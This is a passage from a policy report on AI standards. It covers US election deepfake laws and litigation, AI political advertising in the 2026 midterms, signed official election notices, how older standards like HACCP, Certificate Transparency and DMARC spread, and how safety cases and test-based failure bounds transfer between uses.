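This is a problem for the narrow-first strategy. Limiting a standard to one use helps in medicine, but a law limited to election speech is harder to defend in an American court because it singles out a topic. A labelling law that covers all generated images would avoid that objection, though people could still challenge it for compelling speech. The judge also thought the law was too broad, and suggested limiting it to demonstrably false statements about matters such as the "time, date, place, or manner of voting". An official can look up whether a statement about those matters is correct, but can't look up whether an edited video misrepresents a candidate.

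Challenges to other laws have had mixed results:

- The same judge struck down California's AB 2655, which required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. Legal Newsline reports that this ruling did not reach the First Amendment arguments and covered only X and Rumble.
- In January 2026, another federal judge held Hawaii's law unconstitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes its ban on recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked "changing the voting behavior of voters", which is what most political advertising tries to do.
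- In September, seven weeks before the midterms, a judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinates its advertising. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, describes a ban on using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position.
- Minnesota's ban remains in force while litigation continues. An appeals court refused to suspend it because the legislator who asked had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), so the refusal says little about whether the ban is constitutional.

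The European Union regulates political advertising whether or not AI made it. Since October 2025, political ads have had to carry a label and the name of whoever paid for them, and the rules restrict the use of personal data to target them. The disclosure duty is easier to define because nobody has to decide whether an ad is deceptive. But the rules do not cover people's unpaid political opinions. Google and Meta responded to the rules by ending political advertising in the EU.

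### What AI content did in 2024 and 2026

The best-known study of the 2024 elections is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan, who also argued that safety is not a property of a model, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies, and in one a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

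Kapoor and Narayanan made the cost estimates themselves, and a database of known cases misses fakes that nobody identified. Cost per item also leaves out volume, since AI might let one person make a thousand versions. They reply that distribution is the bottleneck, and that false stories mainly reach people who already agree with them. Consistent with their view, Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good* reports that only 6 percent of more than 1,000 false claims about the US presidential election involved AI.

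AI played a much larger part in the 2026 midterms, mostly in paid advertising. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found 33 that used AI. In September, its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at 164 or more, with just under $80 million spent on them. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. The multiple is that large partly because the 2024 total was small, at most about $62,000 by these figures. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90 percent of the ads.

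The Wesleyan Media Project found AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for signs of AI, and it says it undercounted them. It reports in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that 48 percent of the first 33 ads carried a disclaimer. The share among all AI ads was probably lower, because a disclaimer made an ad easier to find.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses despite this spending. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. These results make it hard to believe that AI ads decided the midterms, but they don't show that the ads had no effect, since nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

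Election results are an even worse measure of whether voters have begun to doubt genuine footage. The experts in Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, worried about this doubt. A politician caught on camera could benefit from it without publishing any fakes.

Chatbots could help voters check what they see, but so far they are better at handling false claims than at detecting fake media. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, with follow-up tests in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

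### Whether elections are a good place to start

Supporters of starting with elections can point out that companies and officials know the date years in advance, which gives them a firm deadline. They also know the official sources of information before the campaign begins. And the public seems to want something done, judging by the number of legislatures that have acted.

A deadline helps only if people can meet it, though. If a standard takes about three years to write, as Pouget and Zuhdi estimate, a committee that started after the November 2026 midterms would miss the 2028 presidential election. The standard's first federal general election would be in 2030, and image generators will have changed several times by then. Primaries and local elections offer more practice, but they probably attract fewer sophisticated attackers. A campaign also leaves little time to correct a mistake. If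 a retinal screener starts missing disease, its maker can take it off the market for repairs, but officials cannot postpone an election while a platform repairs its detector.

Definitions are a bigger obstacle, because a committee could get better at testing detectors with each election and still not agree on whether a satirical deepfake counts as a failure. Election media clearly has none of the four features that make a use a good starting point, while voting equipment has an authority in charge and, where officials audit paper ballots, a way to tell when the system has failed.

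### Signing only official information

A narrower proposal is to authenticate only the dates, polling places, voting rules and results that election offices publish. Each office would sign its notices, for example with Content Credentials. The British government is trialling a similar approach for some of its content.

The proposal avoids most of the difficulties with deepfake laws. An office would be signing its own speech, so no court would have to weigh anyone else's right to speak. The proposal covers almost the same subject that the judge in *Kohls v. Bonta* suggested for a narrower law. One county's signature is useful from the first day, even if other counties sign nothing.

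How much it would help depends on the kind of falsehood.

| False item | Would signed official notices help? |
|---|---|
| A post in a county's name giving the wrong polling place | Yes, if the reader or the platform checks for a signature |
| Invented results in an election office's name | Yes, especially for newsrooms that check before publishing |
| The 2024 robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden told people not to vote | Only a little, since it did not claim to come from an election office |
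| A deepfake of a candidate in an advertisement | No |
| A fabricated news story that a real outlet publishes | No, and the outlet's own signature would make it look more trustworthy |

The fabricated story is a realistic case. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to place almost 100 invented stories in small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven nonexistent reporters. Other rules can sometimes address such misuse, as they did with the robocall. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that its rules on such calls apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

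Signing official notices would therefore do nothing about the AI advertising that received so much money in 2026. It is still worth doing if it is cheap, because a notice giving the wrong polling place can stop someone from voting even if their choice of candidate was already settled. Voters are unlikely to inspect signatures, so the main users would be platforms, newsrooms and chatbots. A chatbot that cannot recognise a fake image could still check whether a notice carries the county's signature.

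Unlike most rules for election media, a rule requiring signed official notices can be tested against a pass mark. Before each election, officials could post 100 signed notices on every major platform and count how many still have a valid signature when readers see them. They could also measure how long an office takes to replace a stolen signing key.

The hardest part would be signing every notice. Suppose a polling place floods on election morning and the town clerk posts the new address from a personal phone, without a signature. If voters have learned to distrust unsigned notices, some will go to the flooded building. Small offices would need a way to sign from a phone, and voters would need a number to call when a signature was missing.

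## Whether standards made for one use have spread to others

Signed election notices would be worth having even if no other field copied them, but supporters of starting narrow also claim that a standard can spread beyond its first use. Most AI standards are too new to show how often that happens, but older standards give some evidence. Food safety rules, website certificate logs and email authentication all spread from one demanding use. A badge for carefully checked websites and a military standard for secure computers mostly did not. A standard for electronic safety systems started as a general one and was later adapted to particular fields.

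### From space food to supermarkets

In the early 1960s, NASA and the food company Pillsbury had to make sure that astronauts would not get food poisoning on the way to the Moon. They began by testing the finished food, but testing destroys it. Stier and Sperber (2009) recall in *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* that manufacturers had to test so much food that little was left to use.

NASA already required its spacecraft contractors to look for every point at which a critical system could fail. The food team borrowed this method by identifying the points in production where a hazard could get in, deciding how to control each one, and taking frequent measurements there. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how the method became Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

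Pillsbury adopted HACCP for its ordinary products after finding glass in a cereal that parents fed to infants. It presented the method at a national conference in 1971, with little immediate effect. That summer, two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' own trade association asked the FDA for rules. Pillsbury trained the agency's inspectors in September 1972, with 11 days in the classroom and 10 in canning plants, and the FDA published its canned food rules in 1973.

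For about two decades no other food had such rules. In 1993, contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain made nearly 700 people ill and killed four children. The meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation to win back customers, and their products came under HACCP in 1996, according to Food Safety News. The FDA also began to require it for seafood and juice. A 2011 law extended similar duties to the other food producers that register with the FDA. The last of them had to comply in 2018, 55 years after NASA began issuing its guidelines.

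By then the original three principles had grown to seven, with additions such as numerical limits at each control point and a plan for what to do when a measurement exceeds them. The limits did not carry over from space food. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three plants in North America, and each plant has its own HACCP plan. As with the tests of medical imaging systems, people could reuse the method but had to set new pass marks.

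The method also works less well on some foods than on others. Stier and Sperber point out that a processor can pasteurise milk, but no comparable step makes raw chicken or lettuce free of germs. They describe the spread of HACCP as mostly voluntary, while NASA gives regulation a larger role. Both accounts are plausible, because an FDA official told NASA that the major American producers had adopted such systems, and made their suppliers adopt them, long before the law required it. It is harder to tell how much illness HACCP prevented, because health authorities got better at detecting outbreaks over the same period.

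### Public logs for website certificates

The certificates that identify websites to browsers come from companies called certificate authorities. An attacker who breaks into an authority can issue certificates for other people's sites. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) explains that Google developed Certificate Transparency after attackers did this to several well-known sites, including Google's own. Authorities submit new certificates to public logs that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. The log returns a signed receipt, which the authority usually puts in the certificate, and the browser checks for it. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

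Google's browser, Chrome, first required logging for the costliest class, extended-validation (EV) certificates. Owners of these pay a premium and wait days or weeks while the authority checks their legal identity. Google's *Certificate Transparency* sets out how the duty grew:

| Start | Certificates covered | Penalty for not logging |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Extended-validation certificates | The site lost its special display but still opened |
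| June 2016 | New certificates from one authority, Symantec | Chrome did not trust the certificate |
| After 30 April 2018 | New certificates from all publicly trusted authorities | Chrome blocked the connection |

The process took three years and four months, partly because Google postponed the last step by six months. Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, gives several reasons for the delay, including protecting users of other browsers and giving companies the controls they needed to manage their own certificates.

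Chrome could move this quickly because the change required work from few companies and nothing from most site owners. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) found that five authorities accounted for 99 percent of certificates in April 2018 and sharply increased their logging as the deadline approached. Apple introduced a similar requirement. By 2024, Chrome and Safari, which together had more than 90 percent of the browser market, accepted only logged certificates, according to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024).

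Extending the logging duty beyond the first class of certificates created a problem that had hardly mattered for that class. Logging makes a site's name public, which is harmless for a bank's main website but awkward for a company with an unannounced product. Google refused to let owners of publicly trusted certificates hide these names, because attackers could hide theirs in the same way.

### From PayPal's email to bulk mail

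Anyone can put PayPal's address in the "From" line of an email. By the mid-2000s, receivers had ways to check whether a message came from the domain it named. But if a message failed, they could not tell whether it was fraudulent or came from an honest sender who had not set up the checks properly.

PayPal dealt with this by private agreement. According to dmarcian, an email authentication company, PayPal began working with Yahoo in 2006, and the next year Yahoo started blocking messages that claimed to be from PayPal but failed the checks. Google made a similar arrangement in 2008. Spam Resource's *Where did DMARC come from?* (2012) quotes an industry insider who said that, at one point, the arrangements blocked an average of 200,000 phishing messages a day.

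PayPal could not negotiate with every mail provider, nor could each provider negotiate with every bank, so in 2010 PayPal organised a wider effort with Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Gmail and Hotmail. The group published a specification called DMARC in January 2012, according to DMARC.org's *History*. Under DMARC, a sender publishes a policy telling receivers what to do with mail that fails the checks, and receivers send back reports.

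The published policy partly solves the problem of the missing mark. Once PayPal has announced that all its mail will pass authentication, a message in PayPal's name that fails is probably a forgery, even if most other domains authenticate nothing. Only PayPal's own mail needs nearly complete coverage. Publishing a strict policy is somewhat risky for a sender, though, because receivers may reject its genuine mail if it misconfigures its settings.

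The British and American governments later required DMARC for their own domains, and in 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began requiring it of bulk senders, according to the website *Email Domain Spoofing & DMARC*. That was 17 years after Yahoo began blocking fake PayPal mail. A forger can fake a shop's domain in the same way as PayPal's, even though the shop's newsletter has little to do with payment fraud. Attackers have adapted by registering similar-looking domains or putting a trusted name beside an unrelated address, and DMARC prevents neither.

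### The extended-validation badge

Extended-validation certificates were supposed to help the public as well as Google's engineers. Browsers displayed the site owner's legal name next to the address, so a bank's customers could notice if the name was missing from a fake site. Most websites used cheaper certificates that proved only control of the domain.

Google tested whether people relied on this badge. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) analysed two weeks of data from an experiment that removed it for 1 percent of users of Chrome's main release and kept it for another 1 percent, with millions of installations in each group. If people depended on the badge, those who lost it should have left the sites sooner, submitted fewer forms or been less willing to let Chrome fill in their card details. Most of these measures did not change.

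The users were visiting genuine sites, so the experiment imitated only an attack in which everything except the badge looks right. A missing badge might matter more if the address already looked suspicious. But in surveys of more than 1,800 people, Thompson and colleagues found no evidence that the badges in Chrome or Safari affected how comfortable people felt about logging in. The name in the badge could be confusing even when it was correct. The personal finance site mint.com, for example, displayed "Intuit Inc."

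Safari stopped showing the name in 2018. In 2019 Google announced that Chrome would move it into a panel that opens when users click the padlock, and Mozilla planned a similar change to Firefox, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*.

The logging rule and the badge both first applied to the same certificates and depended on the same browsers. Logging spread because software could check for a receipt on every connection and refuse to continue without one, whereas the badge protected people only if they noticed it was missing.

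### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. In 1983 it published criteria for grading them, known as the Orange Book. Lipner, one of its reviewers, calls the result a cautionary tale in the history *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

The grades ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At C2, users could decide who else saw their files. From B1 upwards, the system had to label files by classification and stop everyone, including a file's owner, from passing secrets to people without clearance. Officials expected manufacturers to start at C2 and move up as government and commercial customers demanded these mandatory controls.

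That demand never developed. Of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above, and some of those were for new versions of the same product. The manufacturer Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small.

One reason is that an army worries about the wrong person reading a file, while a company may worry more about someone altering its accounts. Clark and Wilson argued that the main concern in commercial data processing was data integrity, and that protecting it required different mechanisms from those that control disclosure.

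Evaluation was also slow and expensive. By 1990 the government was completing about five evaluations a year, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, and ratings often arrived after newer technology had replaced the product. Sybase spent five years developing a secure database to the B1 criteria and released it in February 1990, but could not expect an official opinion until 1991. The criteria left much to interpretation, and evaluators and manufacturers discussed them in an online forum that accumulated more than 2,500 entries.

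Government buyers often bought unrated systems, even when their own rules called for rated ones, so they created less demand than they could have. A 1987 directive was more effective. It required federal agencies and their contractors to use C2 systems for sensitive data by 1992, and most major manufacturers sought C2 evaluations for their standard operating systems. Commercial customers therefore also got the C2 features, which are now common. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them without the directive.

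The part of the Orange Book that ordinary products could most easily meet did spread, but the mandatory controls, which were the reason for writing the book, remained largely confined to national security.

### A general standard with sector versions

IEC 61508, the general standard that the car and medical device industries adapted, covers electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down overheating chemical reactors. Its first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), was explicitly intended to help people write standards for particular sectors. CLEARSY's *The IEC Standard and its derivatives* lists versions for nuclear power in 2001, the process industries in 2003 and machinery in 2005, as well as a set for railways.

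The sector committees could start from the shared ideas that engineers should manage safety throughout a system's life and should estimate both how likely its devices are to fail and what would happen if they did. This is good evidence for the layered approach that the European Union is trying.

But some of the learning behind the general standard came from a particular use. Fowler's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* traces the standard's roots to the process industries. Those industries still got their own version five years later. Fowler also cites research showing that parts of the transport sector had missed some of the standard's most basic principles, so a well-known general standard was not enough on its own to change what engineers did.

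### Four factors in the spread of a standard

Four factors help to explain these outcomes:

- **A gatekeeper** can extend the duty to new users, as Chrome did.
- **The cost per user falls** because later users can rely on work that someone else has already done.
- **The failure mechanism is the same**, so a safeguard from the first use also works in the next.
- **A machine can run the check**, so nobody has to examine each case.

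| Standard | Gatekeeper | Falling cost per user | Same failure mechanism | Machine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACCP | Yes, but usually after an outbreak | Partly, since each production line needs a plan | Mostly, except in raw foods | Partly, for measurements such as temperature |
| Certificate Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DMARC | Yes, the large mail providers | Yes, compared with private agreements | Yes | Yes |
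| Extended-validation badge | Yes, but browsers withdrew it | No, since people checked each owner | Yes | No |
| Orange Book, B1 and above | Only for government buyers | No | Often not | No |
| IEC 61508 | Different bodies in each sector | Partly, through shared methods | Partly | Mostly not |

All three standards that spread had a gatekeeper and faced much the same failure in their new uses as in their original ones. The badge had both as well, so these two factors are not enough to make a standard spread. HACCP shows that a standard can spread even if people have to do most of the checking, but it took half a century and came after several deaths. Machine checks and falling costs may affect how fast a standard spreads more than whether it spreads. Even their effect on speed is uncertain, because mail software could check DMARC automatically from the start, yet the bulk mail rule did not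 come until 2024.

A gatekeeper also needs a reason to act. Food regulators extended HACCP when frightened industries asked them to. Google had its own users to protect, and it could change the rules with a software update.

### Why famous successes mislead

These cases are a poor guide to how often standards spread, because historians are unlikely to write about a standard that served one industry adequately and went no further. People write histories of HACCP because it reached every supermarket, and of the Orange Book because governments and manufacturers spent so much on it.

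Suppose that 100 standards each start with one use, and 10 of them spread to others. Eight of those 10 have a gatekeeper, but so do 45 of the 90 that don't spread. This means that only eight of the 53 standards with a gatekeeper spread, or 15 percent. The gatekeeper still helps, since only two of the 47 standards without one spread, or about 4 percent. But someone who studied only the successes would find a gatekeeper in 80 percent of them and might expect any standard with a gatekeeper to spread.

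The best-known attempt to draw lessons for AI from older standards is *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. Its organisers looked for fields in which standards were already "well-established". That is a sensible way to learn how successful standards work, but it cannot show how many others failed. Mueller and Yoo likewise base part of their case for private AI standards on the successes of standards for earlier digital technologies.

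The four factors have a related weakness, because it is easy to find explanations for six cases when the outcomes are already known. A fairer test would be to take every standard that one body published for a single industry in, say, 1995, score each on the four factors without looking at what happened next, and then count how many other industries had adopted each one 20 years later.

### What could spread in AI

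The closest precedent for AI in the CSET study is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. NIST wrote it in 2014 for critical infrastructure and by 2018 had revised it to suit "all kinds of organizations". Four years is fast, but the framework is voluntary guidance on managing risk, which is easier to extend than a test that products can fail.

The study's example from construction is LEED, a private standard for green buildings. Developers across North America and Europe adopted it, partly because efficient buildings cost less to run. But it was poorly suited to developing economies, where other standards filled the gap.

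Narayanan and colleagues also describe a danger in the FDA's 510(k) route called "predicate creep", in which small changes from one device to the next add up to a quite different device. With AI, it is harder to tell whether even a small change matters, and two systems that seem equivalent before release may behave differently in different settings.

The same thing could happen to a standard that spreads to new uses. A committee might extend a test for chest X-rays to X-rays of hands, then to photographs of skin, and then to photographs that patients take at home. Each step looks reasonable, but by the last one the lighting, the camera and the person holding it have all changed. The committee would notice this more easily if it compared each new use with the original, not just with the previous one.

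Neither of the existing cases of reuse in AI regulation tests whether a demanding safety check can move from one use to another. China's algorithm registry only collects information, and European machinery makers who rely on the AI Act's standards are applying general standards to one sector.

The pass marks used for medical AI look unlikely to spread far. The FDA's authority over AI is limited to medical products, testing for each new disease requires its own patients and specialists, and errors in diagnosis have different causes from errors in credit scoring. The procedure for approving updates in advance is more likely to spread. A bank could decide which changes to its lending model are allowed and have software test each new version on a fixed set of past applications. The bank would need its own thresholds, just as each food plant needs its own safety limits.

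Signed photographs do well on two of the factors, because software can check a signature and phones can add one at little extra cost. But no platform has the power over photographs that Chrome had over certificates. Chrome could block unlogged certificates because a few authorities could fix nearly all of them, whereas a platform that blocked unsigned photographs today would mostly block genuine ones. A provenance icon that viewers have to look for could also fail as the extended-validation badge did. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings, such as a full-page alert, over passive signs that all is well. For photographs, this would mean warning people when a signature is invalid and expecting less from an icon that appears when it is valid.

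Signed election notices could follow DMARC more closely. One election office and one platform could agree that the platform will hold back any post in the office's name that lacks a valid signature. If that worked, the office could publish the policy for every platform to apply. Health agencies and police forces could do the same, since impersonators can exploit their names too. Similar-looking names would remain a problem, as they are in email.

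Controls on AI agents may have the best chance of spreading. An agent that exceeds its permissions poses a similar problem in a bank and a hospital, and software can record which files it opened and which outside systems it contacted. As with certificate authorities, only a few companies run the strongest models, and they could build these records into their services so that each customer did not have to. A large cloud provider or a government buyer could then refuse to run agents without them. But reviewing the records would be harder than checking a certificate for a valid receipt, because someone would still have to decide which actions the agent should not have taken.

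## Whether a safety case made for one use holds in another

People can apply a standard to a new use even when the evidence behind it doesn't apply there. Suppose a police force wants to transcribe witness interviews with speech-recognition software that doctors at a hospital already use to dictate their notes. The hospital has good results and a safety case for dictation, and the police have to decide how much of that safety case applies to interviews.

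### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that regulators set a goal and left the operator, who knew the plant best, to show how it met that goal. Other British industries adopted them after their own disasters, most recently high-rise housing after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire.

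*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout for safety cases with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. All three depend on the context, meaning the use and the setting, and on unproven assumptions.

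| Part | Hospital dictation | Police interviews | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Errors in notes rarely harm patients | Errors in transcripts rarely mislead a court | No, because the harm is different |
| Context | One doctor in a quiet office, who reads the text before signing it | Several people in an echoing room, and an officer who may only skim the text | No |
| Assumptions | Speakers are adults who want the software to understand them | Some witnesses are children, and some suspects mumble | Only those that the police have checked |
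| Argument | The software makes few errors, and the doctor catches most of them | The same, with an officer in place of the doctor | Yes, if officers really do check |
| Evidence | Error rates on 3,000 dictated notes | None yet from interviews | Partly |

The assumption about adults is based on an example in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) of a speech model trained only on adult voices. Such a model may not work on other voices, so its safety case should state the restriction. The police can then check that assumption. But a hospital would hardly notice that it was relying on only one person speaking at a time, so it might not write this down, and the police would be more likely to miss it.

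### Difficulty is not a single scale

Software that is good enough for a hospital is not necessarily good enough for less serious uses, because uses differ in at least five ways, and a use can be hard in one of them and easy in the others. The table compares a chatbot open to the public with software that reads chest X-rays alongside a radiologist.

| | Supervised X-ray reader | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
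| Severity | A missed tumour can be fatal | Most errors are trivial, but a few can be fatal |
| Variety of inputs | One kind of image from a few kinds of machine | Anything people can type or upload |
| Hostile users | Almost none | Many |
| Supervision | A radiologist looks at the same image | Usually nobody checks the answer |
| Visibility of failure | A later scan or biopsy can reveal it | The developer may never hear of it |

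The X-ray reader is a more demanding use than the chatbot only because its typical failure is more severe. Passing its tests would be little evidence of how a model responds to strangers trying to trick it, or to a worried parent who describes a rash badly. Similarly, a chatbot that has resisted thousands of attacks may still be poor at finding tumours.

Supervision can matter more than the software's accuracy. If the software misses ten of every 100 tumours and a radiologist catches nine of those ten, one patient goes undiagnosed, compared with ten if there is no radiologist. If the radiologist comes to trust the software and catches only five, five patients go undiagnosed. That is five times as many as the clinic's safety case predicted, although the software has not changed.

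A system whose failure would have severe consequences can also operate in a simple environment. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) discuss autonomous vehicles that do limited tasks in protected places, such as a heavy truck in an open mine. The safety requirements may be extreme, for instance if a vehicle carries dangerous material around a chemical plant, but the simple surroundings make the vehicle easier to build and assess. A robot that delivers parcels along a busy pavement could be harder to assess, even though it could do far less damage.

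People are also poor at predicting which inputs a model will get wrong. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid show a picture of street art that an image-recognition model misclassified as a bus. Engineers tend to describe the operating domain in human terms, such as fog and rain, and test in those conditions. Ryan and McDermid warn that this can create false confidence, because the model may work in fog but fail because of something a driver would hardly notice. They propose probing the model to find the limits of its actual domain, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

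### What old test results are worth in a new setting

Suppose a system gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were $q$, the chance of this would be $(1-q)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. Engineers used this kind of reasoning for the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. They tested it in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000.

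The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) work out what happens when the mix changes in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. A simple version of their result sorts situations into classes. Let class $i$ make up a share $a_i$ of the old setting and $b_i$ of the new one, and let the system fail in that class with probability $q_i$. Let $w$ be the largest ratio $b_i/a_i$ for any tested class, and $u$ the share of the new setting that consists of situations nobody has tested. Then

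$$p_{\text{new}} = \sum_{\text{tested}} b_i q_i + \sum_{\text{untested}} b_i q_i \;\le\; w\,p_{\text{old}} + u$$

Tested situations can cause at most $w$ times as many failures as before. The bound assumes that the system always fails in untested ones.

If the hospital's software handled 3,000 notes without a harmful error, the upper bound on its rate of harmful errors is 0.1 percent. In police interviews, one kind of speech might be 20 times as common as in dictation, and 5 percent of the recordings might contain something nobody tested. The bound for interviews is then 20 × 0.1 + 5, or 7 percent, which is 70 times the hospital's bound.

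About 42 error-free interviews of their own would give the police the same 7 percent bound as the 3,000 dictated notes. Even three million error-free notes would only lower the bound for interviews to just over 5 percent, because none of them would cover the untested situations. Seven percent is an upper bound, so the software might do much better, but the old tests alone cannot show that it will.

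Testing rare situations early can make results much more useful elsewhere. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, of which only six tests are in the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2 to 10.2 percent of demands, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent by exact calculation, or 5 percent by their approximation. Another 300 tests of the rarest class, 10 percent more testing overall, would have limited the bound to about 0.2 percent, whichever class grew by ten percentage points. Another 300 tests of every class, 50 percent more testing overall, would have kept it at 0.1 percent. Someone who starts with one demanding use could therefore run extra tests of situations that are rare there but common in the likely next use. For dictation software, these might include a few hundred recordings of people interrupting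 each other.

### When the bound fails

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tests follow the mix of situations in the old setting.
- The trials are independent.
- Someone notices every failure.
- The system stays the same.
- Each class of situation is as likely to cause a failure in the new setting as in the old one.

Bishop and Povyakalo explain why a nuclear protection system can meet such conditions. It restarts from the same state after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next, and every simulated emergency has an obvious right response.

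For most AI systems, test cases are harder to treat as independent. If the 3,000 notes came from only ten doctors, the software may have understood all ten accents and still fail on the next one. In the worst case, the notes amount to only ten independent trials, and the bound on the chance of failure with a new doctor is about 26 percent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) offer a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation, so that assessors do not have to assume it.

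The last assumption fails if people sort situations by features that do not determine how the model behaves. "Adult speaking clearly" may seem like a single class, but the model may respond differently to the same speech over a telephone line than through a studio microphone.

Hostile users cause a more basic problem because they choose the mix of prompts. Ordinary users might type a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards once in 100,000 conversations. An attacker who discovers that prompt can use it every time, which makes $w$ equal to 100,000 and the bound useless. A safety case for a public system therefore needs a separate argument about attacks, however well the system has performed for honest users.

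Engineers also have to estimate $w$ and $u$, and methods for this are immature. A presentation at an AI workshop held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, called current ways of predicting whether a model will succeed in a new setting "largely ad-hoc". It suggested measuring which combinations of conditions appear in the new setting but not in the existing data. For the police, one missing combination might be an elderly witness speaking through an interpreter. Counting these combinations helps, but the police would also need to know how often each one occurs.

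### Stated assumptions and reusable arguments

ISO 26262, the automotive standard, calls a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind a "safety element out of context". The part's maker lists its assumptions about the vehicle, designs the part accordingly, and supplies the list with its evidence. The car maker then checks each assumption and, if one is false, has to change the car, change the part or redo the analysis.

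The maker of the speech software could likewise state that it assumes adult speakers, one voice at a time and a microphone within half a metre. The police could meet the last condition by buying microphones, but they could not always meet the first, because some witnesses are children. Listing assumptions works well when the list is short. But the electric motor that McDermid and colleagues describe was already hard to analyse this way, even though it had only a few possible layouts.

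Engineers can also reuse the structure of an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, covers systems that include machine learning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues distinguish a template, which lays out a whole safety case, from a pattern, a smaller piece of reasoning that can be used in many cases. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues supplies patterns with blanks for the system and for the definition of "sufficiently safe". In one pattern, for a system that leaves its operating domain, the maker has to show that the system recognises the domain's boundary, handles the transition and has a strategy for keeping risk low outside it.

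A template saves work and makes it harder to forget a hazard, but people can fill in the blanks without thinking. The police, for example, could quickly complete the hospital's template without learning anything about interviews. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted the danger of safety cases becoming a paperwork exercise.

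Picardi and colleagues address changes to a system that is already in use. Normally, engineers who retrain a model have to redo its whole safety case. Under "transfer assurance", they would keep the parts that a change does not affect and reassess the rest. To detect changes, they would turn the assumptions in the safety case into monitors. For example, a classifier that is right 87 percent of the time might be judged acceptable on the assumption that it will meet a certain dangerous object only once in ten hours. A monitor would in effect measure $w$ while the system runs, by counting how often the classifier reports that object, and would raise an alarm if the rate increased.

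Picardi and colleagues expect engineers, not software, to decide after an alarm whether to retrain the model or just restrict where it operates. Their monitor relies on the classifier's reports, so it could miss an increase in objects that the classifier fails to recognise. They suggest comparing several sensors or checking reports against other information. For instance, a reported 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a misreading.

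### York's BIG argument

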